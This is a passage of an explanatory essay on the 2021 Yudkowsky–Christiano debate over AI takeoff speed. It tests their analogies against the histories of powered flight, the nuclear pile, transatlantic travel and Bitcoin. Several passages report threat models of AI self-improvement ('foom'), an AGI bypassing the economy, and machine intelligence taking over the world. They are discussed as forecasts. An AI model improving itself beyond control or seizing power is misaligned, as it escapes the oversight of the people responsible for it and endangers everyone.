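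The Chicago pile supports the gradualist case better than the bomb does, because Fermi's team could measure a number that showed the threshold approaching. In 2021, the two sides had no such number for AI. Christiano proposed tracking how fast the computation needed for a given task falls, or how fast output quality or revenue rises at constant spending. Yudkowsky thought the first would be "a cool thing to measure" but not obviously relevant to anything important. Asked whether the rate of AI progress could be measured at all, he answered, "What would even be the Y-axis on that graph?"

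## The Wright brothers and the start of powered flight

Progress in flight is easier to graph than progress in AI, because people recorded how far, how long and how fast each machine flew. Orville and Wilbur Wright, who ran a bicycle business in Dayton, Ohio, made the first controlled flights in a powered aeroplane on 17 December 1903. Yudkowsky had said he could point to their machine, the Flyer, as easily as to the atomic bomb.

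In his logged exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky claimed that the Wright brothers had succeeded by "focusing on stability and building a wind tunnel". He said they had built prototypes before the Flyer, but not ones "that flew but 80% slower". He also said the Flyer had come from outside the places where most of the money for better travelling machines was going.

Christiano replied a week later, in a logged discussion with colleagues, that the Flyer had to get much better before it was important, that flight became more like an industry as it improved, and that this was closely tied to why so few people had worked on it. Summarizing his view, Cotra used the Wrights' aeroplane as her example of a big innovation that arrives as a terrible product and needs a lot of work to become usable.

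### What had flown before the Flyer

Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer, made about 2,000 glides from hills between 1891 and 1896, the longest about 820 feet. He steered by swinging his body. The Wright brothers estimated in *The Early History of the Airplane* that he had spent only about five hours in the air over five years, ten seconds at a time. Lilienthal died after a crash in August 1896.

In the same year Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, showed that an engine could keep a heavier-than-air machine in the air. His unpiloted, steam-driven models had wings about 14 feet across. One flew about 3,300 feet in May and another about 4,800 feet in November. The War Department then paid him to build a piloted version, which fell into the Potomac River on launch in October 1903 and again that December, nine days before the Wrights flew. A writer in the British magazine Flight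 (1909) doubted that the piloted machine would have kept its balance even with a clean launch.

The Wrights began with a glider in 1900 at Kitty Hawk, on the coast of North Carolina. They had hoped for hours of practice but got about two minutes. In September and October 1902 alone, they made nearly 1,000 glides, in winds of up to 36 miles an hour. The Flyer was similar to the gliders but had an engine and propellers. Orville's first flight in it lasted 12 seconds and covered 120 feet. Wilbur made the last flight at noon the same day, and it lasted 59 seconds. A gust then overturned the parked Flyer, and it never flew again.

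| Machine | Pilot | Engine | Longest flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lilienthal's gliders, 1891–96 | Yes | No | About 820 feet |
| Langley's models, 1896 | No | Yes | About 4,800 feet |
| Wright glider, 1901 | Yes | No | Over 300 feet |
| Wright glider, 1902 | Yes | No | Over 600 feet |
| Wright Flyer, 1903 | Yes | Yes | 852 feet |
| Second Wright powered machine, 1904 | Yes | Yes | About 2¾ miles |
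| Third Wright powered machine, 1905 | Yes | Yes | About 24 miles |

Yudkowsky is right that no prototype flew 80 percent slower than the Flyer, but that is because none could have. The Flyer's airspeed on its first flight was about 31 miles an hour, and a machine with the same wings would have fallen long before it slowed to 6. Wilbur had explained the problem in a 1901 lecture by comparing aircraft with boats. The power a boat needs grows with the cube of its speed, so a boat that makes 40 miles an hour on 1,000 horsepower makes 4 on a single horsepower. A flying machine that needs 1,000 horsepower for 50 miles an hour might not stay up below 25, and would need 500 horsepower to fly at 25. Inventors could therefore start with weak engines on water and land but not in the air. Wilbur thought this was why they had solved powered travel on land and water in the nineteenth century and left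 flight to the twentieth.

The minimum power needed for level flight is a threshold set by physics, much as criticality is, and it is the strongest point for Yudkowsky's side. But inventors got around it by using a hill or a strong wind for power. The Wrights' 1901 glider flew at 24 to 33 miles an hour, about as fast as the Flyer. In the autumn of 1903, while they waited for parts, the brothers several times flew the previous year's glider for over a minute, longer than any of the Flyer's flights.

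The gliders therefore count as weaker versions that already flew. They carried a pilot who could control them, but they could not take off from level ground and keep going. Like the Flyer, they were useful only for sport and training. The first flight does not justify certainty about either side's picture. Powered flight did have a threshold, as Yudkowsky supposed, but crossing it added very little at first to what people could do in the air.

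### Control instead of stability

Yudkowsky's phrase about stability is nearly the opposite of the brothers' main idea. A stable aircraft returns to level flight by itself after a gust. Most earlier designers tried to achieve this by setting the wings in a shallow V, hanging the weight low, or adding a tail. The Wrights concluded that such machines rocked back and forth and were safe only in calm air. They decided to leave the balancing to the pilot and build their machine "so that it would not tend to right itself". They even arched the wings downwards towards the tips, the reverse of the usual V.

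The pilot of a Lilienthal glider also balanced it, by shifting his weight. According to Invention & Technology's *The Wright Brothers How They Flew*, the brothers thought this method inferior and possibly fatal. They objected that a pilot's weight and range of movement are limited, while the force of a gust grows with the size of the wings and the speed of the wind. The Wrights let the pilot twist the wings so that the two sides met the air at different angles. The wind then supplied the correcting force, which grew with the disturbance.

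The Wright brothers called their problem "balance" and "equilibrium", so Yudkowsky identified the right problem if that is all he meant by "stability". But "focusing on stability" better describes Langley, whose unmanned models flew steadily.

If control was the missing piece in powered flight, it arrived over about six years. Control was partly a skill, and people acquire skills gradually. After the brothers' first season, Wilbur listed among his conclusions that "practice is the key to the secret of flying". The controls also took time to develop. In 1901 the brothers found that twisting the wings sometimes turned the machine the wrong way, because the raised angle slowed the wing that was supposed to lift. They fixed this with a movable rudder. The Flyer's front rudder was so sensitive that the machine kept rising suddenly and darting for the ground. In 1904 they found that their machine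 could tip over sideways in a turn whatever the pilot did, and they did not fully overcome this until the end of September 1905.

### The wind tunnel and the other pieces

Wilbur made a missing-piece argument himself in his 1901 lecture, two years before the Flyer. He divided the problem of flight into wings, power, and balancing and steering. He thought inventors had already solved the first two to a certain extent, since a machine weighing 8,000 pounds had lifted itself in the 1890s. It then crashed because its operators could not balance it. Once somebody worked out balance and steering, he said, "the age of flying machines will have arrived".

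He was wrong about the wings, and the brothers already had reason to suspect it, because their glider that summer had produced scarcely a third of the lift predicted by the standard tables. Wilbur attributed the shortfall to four causes and gave figures for three. The brothers' wind gauge read nearly 15 percent too high, and since lift depends on the square of the wind speed, correcting this alone cut the expected lift to about 76 percent of the calculated value. The standard coefficient for air pressure was at least 20 percent too large, which cut the expected lift by a further factor of 0.83. Lilienthal's figure for a curved wing at a shallow angle was nearly 50 percent too large, which cut it by another factor of 0.67. Together, these corrections give about 42 percent of the calculated lift. The fourth cause, interference between the upper and lower wings, could account for the rest of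 the shortfall.

According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's chronology, Wilbur told the engineers in Chicago on 18 September 1901 that the published figures seemed to be wrong, and by 6 October the brothers were testing small model wings on a bicycle wheel. They then built a wind tunnel, a wooden box with a fan at one end, and measured nearly 50 model surfaces at every 2½ degrees from 0 to 45. They found that a flat square caught more pressure at 30 degrees than at 45, which seemed so odd that they nearly rejected the result. To check it, they fixed two flat plates to a weather vane at 80 degrees to each other. If their figures were right, the vane would not point straight into the wind but would settle with one plate at about 30 degrees and the other at about 50, which it did. After these tests they attributed most of the missing lift to the pressure coefficient, which they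 cut from 0.005 to about 0.0033, and concluded that Lilienthal's table was roughly right for the wing he had measured.

Yudkowsky was right about the wind tunnel. The Wright brothers made a stronger claim than he did, writing that their laboratory results "alone made an early solution of the flying problem possible".

The propellers were another missing piece. The brothers had expected to borrow the theory from ship engineers but found that none existed. Over several months they developed their own, treating a propeller as a wing that travels in a spiral. Their first pair turned 66 percent of the engine's power into useful work, about a third more than the propellers of Langley or Hiram Maxim, the builder of the 8,000-pound machine.

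The engine was the one piece that had been improving steadily without the Wright brothers. Introducing the lecture *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (Wright, 1901), the engineer Octave Chanute said that 15 years earlier the lightest steam engine had weighed 60 pounds per horsepower. Wilbur said that several builders had since reached 9. The Flyer used about 12 horsepower, so at 60 pounds per horsepower its engine would have weighed 720 pounds, nearly as much as the whole machine with Orville on it. The brothers' own engine weighed about 15 pounds per horsepower, which was more than the best of its day but light enough.

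The airplane therefore needed at least three new pieces, plus an engine, and engines had become light enough some years before. This is closer to Yudkowsky's account of AlphaFold 2, in which one team combined many parts, than to a machine missing only its last part. The engine's history also qualifies his point about money. The Wrights did come from outside the big transport industries, but they could fly when they did partly because those industries had spent heavily on light engines.

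### Performance after 1903

Working with one mechanic and their own money, the Wright brothers improved on the Flyer extremely fast. In November 1904 Wilbur flew about 2¾ miles, and on 5 October 1905 he flew about 24 miles in 39 minutes, circling a field near Dayton. That was roughly 150 times the distance of their longest flight in December 1903, less than 22 months earlier, which works out to a doubling every three months.

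Both sides can use these figures. The first version was very poor, as Christiano expects. But its builders had a machine they called practical less than two years after one that barely flew. That is less than half the time a slow takeoff in his sense requires, and even the 1905 machine was not used anywhere in the economy. After flying it for 39 minutes, the brothers put it away and did not fly again until May 1908.

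AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records*, which covers records up to 1976, identifies only one jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate, the Fairey Delta 2's record of 1956. The jet reached 1,132 miles an hour, 310 more than the previous record of 822. Records had been rising by an average of 16 miles an hour each year, so the jump equaled about 19 years of progress. Records then rose by 129 miles an hour each year until 1965. AI Impacts took the data from Wikipedia without verifying them, but the jump is large enough that small corrections would not erase it.

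The speed of crossing the Atlantic behaved quite differently. AI Impacts found seven jumps of more than ten years in the fastest passenger crossings since Columbus, and aeroplanes made five of them:

| Year | Aircraft | Speed in knots | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1919 | Vickers Vimy bomber, first non-stop flight | 106 | 351 |
| 1938 | Focke-Wulf Condor | 174 | 19 |
| 1945 | Lockheed Constellation | 288 | 25 |
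| 1973 | Concorde | 1,035 | 19 |
| 1974 | SR-71 | 1,569 | 21 |

The fastest liners before the First World War crossed at about 26 knots, so the Vimy was four times as fast. Yet it was no faster than the best racing aeroplanes of 1913, which had reached about 127 miles an hour over a short course. The record speed for a crossing jumped because the range of aircraft had grown until one could fly from Newfoundland to Ireland, not because aircraft had suddenly become faster. The case matches the analogy of the boat and the island, and it is the best evidence in the history of flight for Yudkowsky's view that smooth technical progress can have abrupt results.

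An observation by AI Impacts helps Christiano's case. The Atlantic speed record rose in small steps while shipping lines competed hard for it, and in large steps in the era of airlines, which seem to have cared less about it. AI Impacts thought this weakly supported the idea that jumps happen in measures that get little attention.

The aeroplane made no jump on some measures, such as altitude. AI Impacts (2015) lists six jumps in the altitude reached by man-made objects, all by balloons, a gun, rockets and some pellets. Balloonists had reached 7,280 metres by 1803, a century before the Flyer rose about three metres.

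### Whether the brothers knew a secret

On 23 September 2021, in the log of Christiano, Ngo and colleagues, Bensinger tried to work out what the two sides disagreed about in the case of the Wright brothers. He guessed that Yudkowsky thought the Wrights knew a "secret", an idea Bensinger took from the investor Peter Thiel, meaning important information that few people have and that gives its owner an edge. He guessed that Christiano thought plenty of people could see roughly how to build an aeroplane, or could have found out, but did not bother because there was no money in it.

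Yudkowsky thought Christiano would accept that the Wright brothers could have had a secret, but only because the industry was tiny and the invention nearly worthless in itself. Christiano more or less agreed. He said the brothers "knew a bit of stuff", but that it generally takes a lot of stuff to make something valuable, and that larger rewards usually attract more people.

The record does not fit the idea that others had judged the prize too small. Maxim had spent $100,000. The French government had paid for a machine by Clément Ader, and the American government was paying for Langley's. These people wanted an aeroplane but failed to build one. Most others stayed away because they thought it impossible. The Wrights recalled that by 1900 the public put believers in flight in the same class as inventors of perpetual motion, and Chanute told his fellow engineers in 1901 that the subject carried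 an "odium". The brothers fit Christiano's account better, since they took up flying as a sport and at first had no thought of getting their money back.

The Wrights also had valuable knowledge, but they kept only part of it secret. In 1901 Wilbur told a room of engineers that control was the unsolved problem and described how he twisted the wings, and their society printed the lecture. The brothers kept their wind-tunnel tables private. Rivals in Europe had the lecture but not the tables, and they were slow to use it. Henri Farman flew the first officially observed one-kilometre circle in Europe in January 1908, more than three years after Wilbur first flew a circle. That lead was about as long as the American lead in nuclear weapons.

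One reader of the 2021 log argued that the brothers made little money because they threw this lead away, putting lawsuits over their 1906 control-system patent ahead of building a business and improving the machine. The dates support only part of this. At the end of 1908 Wilbur was still far ahead, with a flight of 77 miles in France. By the last week of August 1909 Farman had flown 112 miles at a meeting in Reims, and the Wrights had filed their first suit, against the American builder Glenn Curtiss, only that month. The lawsuits may explain why the brothers later fell further behind, but they had already lost the lead. The two and a half years in which they did not fly, for fear that someone would copy them before they had a contract, probably hurt them more.

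### What the first aeroplanes were worth

In the spring of 1904 about a dozen reporters came to see the Wrights' second powered machine, which slid off the end of its track without rising. When they later heard about flights of several minutes, they were hardly interested, because airships had already flown for longer and they saw no essential difference. As a judgement about transport in 1904, this was sound. Alberto Santos-Dumont had flown an airship round the Eiffel Tower in 1901, staying up for about half an hour, and the first aeroplane was worse than the airship at nearly everything a customer might have wanted.

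The brothers began offering their machine to the American government in January 1905. In February 1908 the Army signed a contract for one that could fly at 40 miles an hour and carry two men and enough fuel for 125 miles. To meet these requirements, the brothers fitted a larger engine and a second seat. An accident during the trials that September killed the passenger, Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge. The Army paid $30,000 for the machine it finally accepted in August 1909, more than five and a half years after the first flight.

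These sums allow a rough test of Christiano's rule of thumb that even a successful project seldom returns much more than ten times its cost. The Wrights had spent about $1,000 on materials by the end of 1903. In November 1909 investors in New York paid them about $100,000 in cash, plus shares and royalties, to form a company. Together with the Army's payment, that is about 130 times the cost of the materials. But the brothers had also put in a decade of work. If each man's time was worth $1,000 a year, the whole cost was about $21,000 and the return about sixfold. That fits his rule, although the shares and royalties would raise the figure, and the value to everyone else was vastly larger.

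Scheduled passenger flights took longer. The transport geographers Bowen and Rodrigue date the first to 1 January 1914, when a plane flew across the bay between Tampa and St Petersburg in Florida. The war that began that summer did far more for aviation than any airline had. The combatants built well over 100,000 aircraft, and when the war ended, thousands of pilots were out of work and a great many aircraft were available cheaply. Even so, according to The Saturday Evening Post's *Now Boarding* (2026), air travel took over two decades to become mainstream after passenger service began. Transatlantic air travel took longer still. According to Air & Space Magazine's *The Dawn of Transatlantic Flight*, 312,000 passengers flew across the Atlantic in 1950, 31 years after the Vimy's 351-year jump, and shipping companies began to give up their liner services only in the 1950s.

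The history of flight clearly supports Christiano on economic value. The Flyer had to become much better before it mattered, and as it improved, aviation became an industry with many firms and large government budgets. Observers had ten years of warning before the first air war and about five decades before shipping companies began to give up their liners. His explanation of why so few people worked on flight is weaker, because many of those who stayed away doubted that it was possible.

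Bensinger objected to the lesson because physics does not depend on what people find impressive. He agreed that the first AGI would be poor compared with later ones, but did not see why it had to be poor compared with the AI that came before it. He thought one should estimate a prototype's effect from how that particular technology works. The two main examples in the debate support him. At the minimum performance needed to fly, an aeroplane can barely lift one man lying on his stomach, which is far short of what commercial passenger flight requires. A fission bomb that meets the minimum conditions to work can already destroy a city. In each case people could have worked this out in advance from the power needed to stay in the air or the mass needed to sustain a chain reaction, but nobody in 2021 could do the same calculation for AGI.

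## The 2021 dispute over whether past technologies predict AI

Neither side had a calculation for AGI like the one Fermi made for his pile, so both had to decide which past technologies, if any, AGI would resemble. Their logged discussions in late September 2021 were largely about that choice.

### An innovation or an industry

On 21 September, Christiano contrasted nuclear weapons with the ordinary technologies he expected AI to resemble, from semiconductors to genome sequencing. He added that Yudkowsky probably thought AI would resemble past technologies in general, that this implied a fast takeoff, and that only an odd choice of cases could imply a slow one.

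Yudkowsky asked whether AGI was more like an innovation or more like a performance measure for a whole industry, a distinction Christiano accepted. An innovation is something that somebody builds, and it can start working on a particular day. An industry's performance, such as the price of solar power, depends on the work of many firms, so one advance seldom changes it much.

Christiano thought innovations rarely have big effects while they are still innovations. They start small and become more like industries as they grow. He considered deep learning a stereotypical example. AlexNet was a prototype that quickly changed what people believed was possible, while later advances were larger but surprised fewer people. New ideas increasingly helped a model no more than a modest increase in its size would have. Christiano thought more and more people could see the roadmap. Yudkowsky replied, "I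 sure wasn't imagining there was a roadmap to AGI!"

Yudkowsky also suspected that people who like smooth graphs can always find an industry that has one. World output was the smoothest measure he knew that nobody had to hand-pick, but he did not think its smoothness helped Christiano's case. Output adds up so many products, each with its own bottlenecks, that a leap in one hardly changes the total. He therefore expected AI to have little effect on output until an AGI could bypass the economy entirely. He compared this to making an artificial bacterium, where having 95 percent of the technology for a self-copying organism does not give even 10 percent of the impact. If he is right, steady growth in output is not evidence that a jump is far off.

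Christiano replied that nobody had hand-picked the gradual cases. He said people had looked at every example they could find, and almost none resembled what Yudkowsky imagined.

Christiano also tried to put AGI on an industry-style graph. He suggested plotting how long a given AI would take to improve itself to the point of "foom", and guessed that this time was halving about every year. Two years is about 8,800 times as long as two hours, or 13 halvings, so on that trend an AI that needs two years would arrive about 13 years before one that needs two hours. The interval would be shorter if AI sped up the halving, but Christiano still expected it to be years. Yudkowsky agreed that the two-year AI would come first, but did not think it would clearly come more than two years earlier.

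Cotra thought Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about how long the weakest AI capable of takeoff would need. A weak enough AI never takes off, however long it runs, so as AI improves, the time needed must at some point drop from infinity to a finite number. She guessed that Yudkowsky expected that number to be small and Christiano expected it to be large, and Christiano agreed that this was probably their main disagreement. He later said that GPT-3, after five person-years of engineering, would eventually take off if it ran on perfectly reliable hardware. Ngo found this claim wild, though Christiano had allowed that it might take billions of years.

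Soares described the disagreement using the Wright brothers. In Christiano's picture, AlexNet was the AI equivalent of the Flyer, and researchers were already making the kind of slow progress that led from the first flight to the airliner. In Yudkowsky's, AI had not yet reached its first flight because large insights were still missing.

### How much work, and how many people

Two days later, Christiano reduced his view of technology to two general claims:

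1. It usually takes a lot of work to make something valuable, which he called a strong empirical fact about technology.
2. Bigger returns usually attract more people, which he called a slightly less strong fact about sociology.

He said that the more people have searched an area, the more confident one can be that doing much better will take a lot of effort. He thought this pattern was extremely strong in big fields such as machine learning and semiconductors.

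Yudkowsky agreed that things often take a lot of work but said the conclusion also required that AGI cost something like $100 billion, that several parties invest $10 billion first, and that this $10 billion buy a large part of the benefit. He thought some breakthroughs take 20 or 200 people, and that core research teams often work badly above about 50.

He also doubted that investors find opportunities as early as the second claim implies. That week, share prices were falling over the troubles of Evergrande, a Chinese property company he had been reading about for weeks. He thought markets had also reacted late to Covid and to the mortgage crisis. If traders with so much at stake can be late, he asked, why must companies invest in weak AI early enough to smooth its effects? The example is not strong, because the fall was only about 1.5 percent between Friday's close and Tuesday's opening,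 and even an efficient market should move suddenly when news arrives. Share prices also do not measure how much engineering a product needs, which is the subject of Christiano's first claim.

Bitcoin is a better example for Yudkowsky. He had already used it, along with Amazon, as a case with no slightly weaker predecessor. According to *Bitcoin Is Worse Is Better* (2011), everything Bitcoin needed had been available for many years, and its inventor combined decades-old pieces in an extremely unpopular way. In the early 1990s, Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta had patented the blockchain, a chain of records each tied to the one before. Several people had tried to create digital cash. Bitcoin's main new idea was to choose between competing versions of the record by accepting the longest chain.

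Cryptocurrency comes close to a true missing piece. It also counts against Christiano's second claim, because an enormous return was available for years while few people tried this approach. His first claim holds up better. In 2010, cryptocurrency was still small and hard to use, and it took most of the next decade and a great deal of other people's work to become a major business.

On 28 September, Yudkowsky extended the argument to people. He had heard that Steve Jobs, with nearly unlimited money, could not find anybody 90 percent as good as himself to run Apple. Yudkowsky had also spent years writing for young people who might become like him, and thought this had largely failed. He argued that exceptional people have no close equals, even among billions of people with nearly identical brains, and he saw no reason why the leading AI project should have close rivals.

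Shulman replied that ordinary statistics explain the Jobs case. Someone in the top thousandth at three unrelated things is one in a billion, so there may be no second candidate. He thought data on income, market share and innovation lead times should be used in the same way, and that they suggest leading developers will be a few months to a few years ahead of their rivals. Ngo asked for a source for the account of the search for Jobs's successor, and Yudkowsky said he was recalling a conversation.

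Yudkowsky's deeper complaint was that gradualists decide which cases count after seeing how they turned out. He compared this to saying that a coin always lands heads on "Heady" occasions, when an occasion counts as Heady partly because the coin landed heads. Christiano replied that he simply expected progress in a field to resemble past progress in that field, and technology in general to resemble past technology. He said Yudkowsky must be doing something similar, or he would be astonished every year by the boring progress in batteries and solar panels. Christiano concluded that their real disagreement had to be about AGI, which he thought was like existing AI and Yudkowsky thought was more like the arrival of humans.

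### A superbomb forecast in 1800

Bensinger and Shah debated at length from 23 to 28 September whether history still matters to a forecaster who knows what sort of thing AGI is. Bensinger started from points he thought everybody accepted. He said history is like a well-designed game, in which nobody finds a cheat code that makes them a god, but general intelligence has taken over the world once, so it shouldn't seem "bonkers" that machine intelligence could do so too. He was confused that anyone who accepted this could still find it bonkers that an obscure project might produce such an AI.

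He asked the others to imagine an alien in 1800 predicting that new physics would let people build bombs able to destroy cities. Nearly all that is strange about this prediction is the claim that such bombs are possible. Whether governments or a lone inventor would build the first one depended on the physics, which turned out to require rare materials and huge factories. An efficient market would not have helped predict this, because even the best investors do not know undiscovered physics.

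Shah asked Bensinger to suppose that, in many fields, new discoveries very rarely have a large immediate impact. One response is that the fields are unrelated, so the pattern is no evidence about the next field. Another is that some unknown reason makes such discoveries rare everywhere. Shah thought it reasonable to expect an unexplained pattern to continue. Bensinger accepted the form of the argument but doubted that it was strong enough.

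Bensinger then argued that anyone who thinks sudden superhuman AI very unlikely because nothing so large has happened before should, in 1800, also have thought it very unlikely that the superbomb would destroy the whole Earth. He thought this reasoning was flatly wrong, since a bomb's output depends on physics and the history of boat and building sizes is almost no evidence about it. He acknowledged that the bomb did not destroy the Earth, and that somebody in 1800 might have had some valid reason to suspect it wouldn't. A forecaster who relied on the low base rate would therefore have been right about the outcome, but Bensinger objected to the forecaster's confidence.

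Shah said that if one technology in 20 had this kind of outsized effect, he would start with a probability of 5 percent in 1800, then raise it because "totally new physics" is an important detail. For AI he also started at about 5 percent, but he saw no detail that should move him much. He said nobody would expect anything special to happen the first time conventional bombs became big enough to demolish a football stadium, and asked why AGI shouldn't likewise be ordinary AI on a larger scale.

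Bensinger said he was relying on a known case, humans, and not on mysterious new physics. Human brains turned out to be able to do particle physics, although nothing in our ancestors' lives required it. He thought that if a technology amounts to "inventing a new human", the rate at which technologies in general take over the world no longer matters, just as the fact that most shops don't sell books gives a person in a bookshop no reason to worry that it may not have the book they want.

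Shah did not see why the brain should be a different kind of thing from a neural network that recognises images. He gave the example of a random sentence generator producing the claim that Alice, a real person in the United States, keeps a fake skeleton hidden in her home. Someone who knows nothing else about her can reasonably put the probability below 10 percent, but should raise it a lot on learning that she runs a haunted house every Halloween. He thought AI forecasters did not yet have that kind of specific evidence.

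Ngo defended a wider use of history, arguing that past cases might share deep similarities with AI, and that they also show how often people make great leaps of insight and whether forecasters tend to exaggerate the difference between old and new technologies. Bensinger answered that neither kind of evidence helps predict the superbomb's yield. Even if an easy path and a hard path both lead to the bomb, knowing which one people will take does not tell you how powerful it will be.

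Shah agreed with this last answer but still thought most of the disagreement was about whether AGI involves something like totally new physics. He guessed that it does not, and was more confident if AGI comes soon, presumably because there would be less time to replace today's methods.

### What the 5 percent depends on

An example with invented figures illustrates the effect of that one judgement. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 technologies make a large jump, which is Shah's 5 percent, and that 30 of these 50, but only 57 of the other 950, rely on a mechanism as new as nuclear fission was. Then 30 of the 87 technologies with a new mechanism jump, or 34 percent, compared with 20 of the 913 without one, or 2 percent. If q is the probability that AGI needs a new mechanism, the probability of a jump is about 0.34q + 0.02(1 − q).

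| Probability that AGI needs a new mechanism | Probability of a large jump |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 5 percent |
| 50 percent | 18 percent |
| 90 percent | 31 percent |
| 100 percent | 34 percent |

A forecaster who shares Shah's doubts stays at about 5 percent, and one who is nearly sure that AGI needs something new ends up above 30 percent. Bensinger had said he would not be confused by someone who gave a world like Yudkowsky's a 25 percent chance and thought 90 percent confidence was bonkers. On these figures, 25 percent corresponds to a q of about 70 percent.

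Certainty that the mechanism is new is not enough to justify a 90 percent probability of a jump. Even if new mechanisms were rarer, appearing in only 1 percent of the technologies without jumps, that certainty would give 76 percent. To go higher, a forecaster needs to know something about this particular mechanism, as Bensinger's bookshop example implies. Nuclear physicists had that knowledge in 1940. Nobody in the 2021 discussion produced equivalent knowledge about intelligence, although Yudkowsky believed that human evolution supplied part of it.

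In response to Shah's starting point, Sempere commented that his own survey had found big jumps in as many as 24 percent of technologies. Shah thought that was a reasonable figure for a jump at some point in a technology's history, but he was estimating the chance of one around human level. He also argued that AI had already had 60 years of effort, that nobody could point to anything that should cause a jump, and that the jump in question was far larger than most of those in Sempere's survey. These considerations put his estimate well below 5 percent before he allowed for being wrong. He gave more probability to a milder event, such as output doubling in one year without an earlier four-year doubling.

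Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, worried that if he followed Bensinger's reasoning and gave a jump more than a 5 percent chance because its likelihood is simply a fact about physics, he would have to give as much to countless startups with plausible plans to transform their industries. Thiel had invested in many such companies making physical products, and Karnofsky did not think any had come close to its original vision. Soares noticed that each side had the same complaint about the other's idea. Yudkowsky and Bensinger could not apply gradualism without making bad predictions about Steve Jobs, and Christiano and Karnofsky could not apply the idea of secrets without making bad predictions about startups.

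In a separate exchange, a critic asked Christiano to imagine a universe in which a particle collider could destroy the planet. Its economic history might look just like ours, yet it would be foolish to argue that the collider must be safe because it costs such a small share of world output. Christiano replied that he was predicting fairly continuous growth in what AI systems can do, not that AI is safe. The example shows that economic trends cannot rule out a physical danger, but not that a particular danger is likely.

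One reader of the log suggested that the first version of a technology tends to be weak when its builders lack a theory of how it works. Thomas Savery built the first commercial steam engine in 1698, 126 years before Sadi Carnot worked out the theoretical limits of such engines, so early builders improved them by trial and error. The builders of the atomic bomb had the theory first. The reader overstated the case by calling the first bombs close to the physical optimum, since very little of the uranium in the Hiroshima bomb fissioned. The contrast still favours the gradualists, because researchers have mostly developed deep learning by trial and error too, without a theory that predicts what the next system will do.

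### How Alexander retold it

Alexander brought these arguments to a general audience in April 2022 with *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. He warned readers that he would tell the story as if it had all happened at once, so passages from Christiano's 2018 essay read like replies in a live debate, although Yudkowsky was commenting on them more than three years later.

Alexander compared much of the dispute to the old joke about "reference class tennis." In his parody, one player says that AI will be slow because its metal case makes it like a turtle, and the other says that it will be fast because it is dangerous, like a tiger. He thought Yudkowsky and Christiano both tried hard to avoid this game but did not entirely succeed. He noted that Yudkowsky had rejected analogies in principle in 2013 but then kept using chimpanzees as one.

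Alexander's retelling simplified both sets of analogies. In his version, Yudkowsky says that people go from having no nuclear bomb to having one, without a "slightly worse nuke" in between. This omits the cost figures that mattered to Christiano, and Yudkowsky's own remark that a nearly critical pile existed an hour before the first reactor ran. Alexander also presents the Wright brothers as the inventors of the first plane that could fly at all, without mentioning the gliders. On the other side, he listed ships among the inventions that improved gradually, although the *Great Eastern* is one of the ten largest jumps AI Impacts found. He left out the Bensinger–Shah exchange, including its argument about when a base rate stops applying.

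He did offer his own version of Shah's position, in which someone walks a thousand miles across a gently sloping plateau and meets three cliffs. A claim that a bigger cliff lies just out of sight needs more evidence than a claim that the slope continues. He also scaled the timeline of human evolution to the history of AI. The 7 million years since our common ancestor with chimpanzees are 1.4 percent of the 500 million years since the Cambrian period, and 1.4 percent of the history of AI since 1955 is about one year. He called the comparison forced.

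He also reported a dispute about whether smooth measures are the right ones. Matthew Barnett had pointed out that the GPT models mostly continued an existing trend in perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that you can't tell from a particular perplexity score which abilities a model will have. Yudkowsky called it a shell game to answer questions about surprising abilities with smooth trends in something else. Christiano offered to make gradualist predictions about jobs, revenue or any benchmark people were already measuring, and asked Yudkowsky to propose a better measure if he disliked those. That was a fair request, but the difficulty remained, because a forecaster in 2021 could extend the perplexity curve without knowing which point on it mattered.

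Alexander's verdict was "Paul absolutely, Eliezer directionally", based on a forecast and a survey. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimated probability of a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense fell by about 4 points after the debate, to 69 percent, so forecasters still favoured Christiano but had moved slightly towards Yudkowsky. In a simple survey by Rafael Harth, the median moved from 5 to 7 on a scale from 1 (strongly Christiano) to 9 (strongly Yudkowsky).

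### An undiscovered approach

In 2025, Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, revived the case for a sudden takeoff. He thought nearly everyone in AI safety now assumed that large language models would improve smoothly into superintelligence. He expected them never to reach it, and thought researchers would eventually find a very different method based on what he called a "simple(ish) core of intelligence".

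His evidence was the human cortex, which he described as more or less one learning algorithm repeated across about 100 million similar units. Its design must fit in a small genome, and people have invented farming, science and rockets without any change to it. He guessed that an AI using such an algorithm could learn from scratch on something like a single gaming graphics card. He thought it might take at most 30 person-years of research, over two calendar years, to get from a seemingly irrelevant method to superintelligence, so he did not expect economic output to double over four years beforehand.

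This is a missing-piece argument, and Byrnes faced the historical objection directly. He conceded that it is rather rare for a very profitable technology to have a sudden breakthrough that could have happened many years earlier. But he named four examples:

- wheels on suitcases
- the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, whose thickest part is closer to the batter's hands
- the original Bitcoin
- arguably, nuclear chain reactions

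The suitcase and the bat show that people can overlook a simple improvement for decades, even in a sport where teams pay fortunes for a small advantage. Neither changed much outside its own market, so they don't show that an overlooked idea can transform the world. Bitcoin is a better example, though it took years to grow. Nuclear chain reactions did transform the world, but they were not overlooked for long. Byrnes admitted that they had to wait for advances in physics, and replied that a similar gap in understanding may now be delaying the next kind of AI.

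He also compared the problem to the Riemann hypothesis, which was then unsolved despite a million-dollar prize. A proof might turn out to be simple once found, he wrote, but money does not guarantee that anyone finds it. Byrnes argued that language models get nearly all their power from imitating human text and so have a natural ceiling near existing human knowledge. One reader doubted this because developers can also train models by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as formal proofs, which might let the models solve kinds of problems that people cannot. Byrnes did not expect such training to be enough. As an example of what language models could not do, he gave founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help.

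In the most detailed reply, a commenter applied Christiano's basic argument to a new method. Before anyone has the complete algorithm, the commenter argued, someone will have an inefficient version, which companies will combine with language models and run on enormous computers. The commenter expected that, more than a year before a gaming card could train a superintelligence, a much larger cluster would train a system that automates big parts of AI research. The commenter also denied that a simple core implies quick development, since a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, but reaching those models took years of research.

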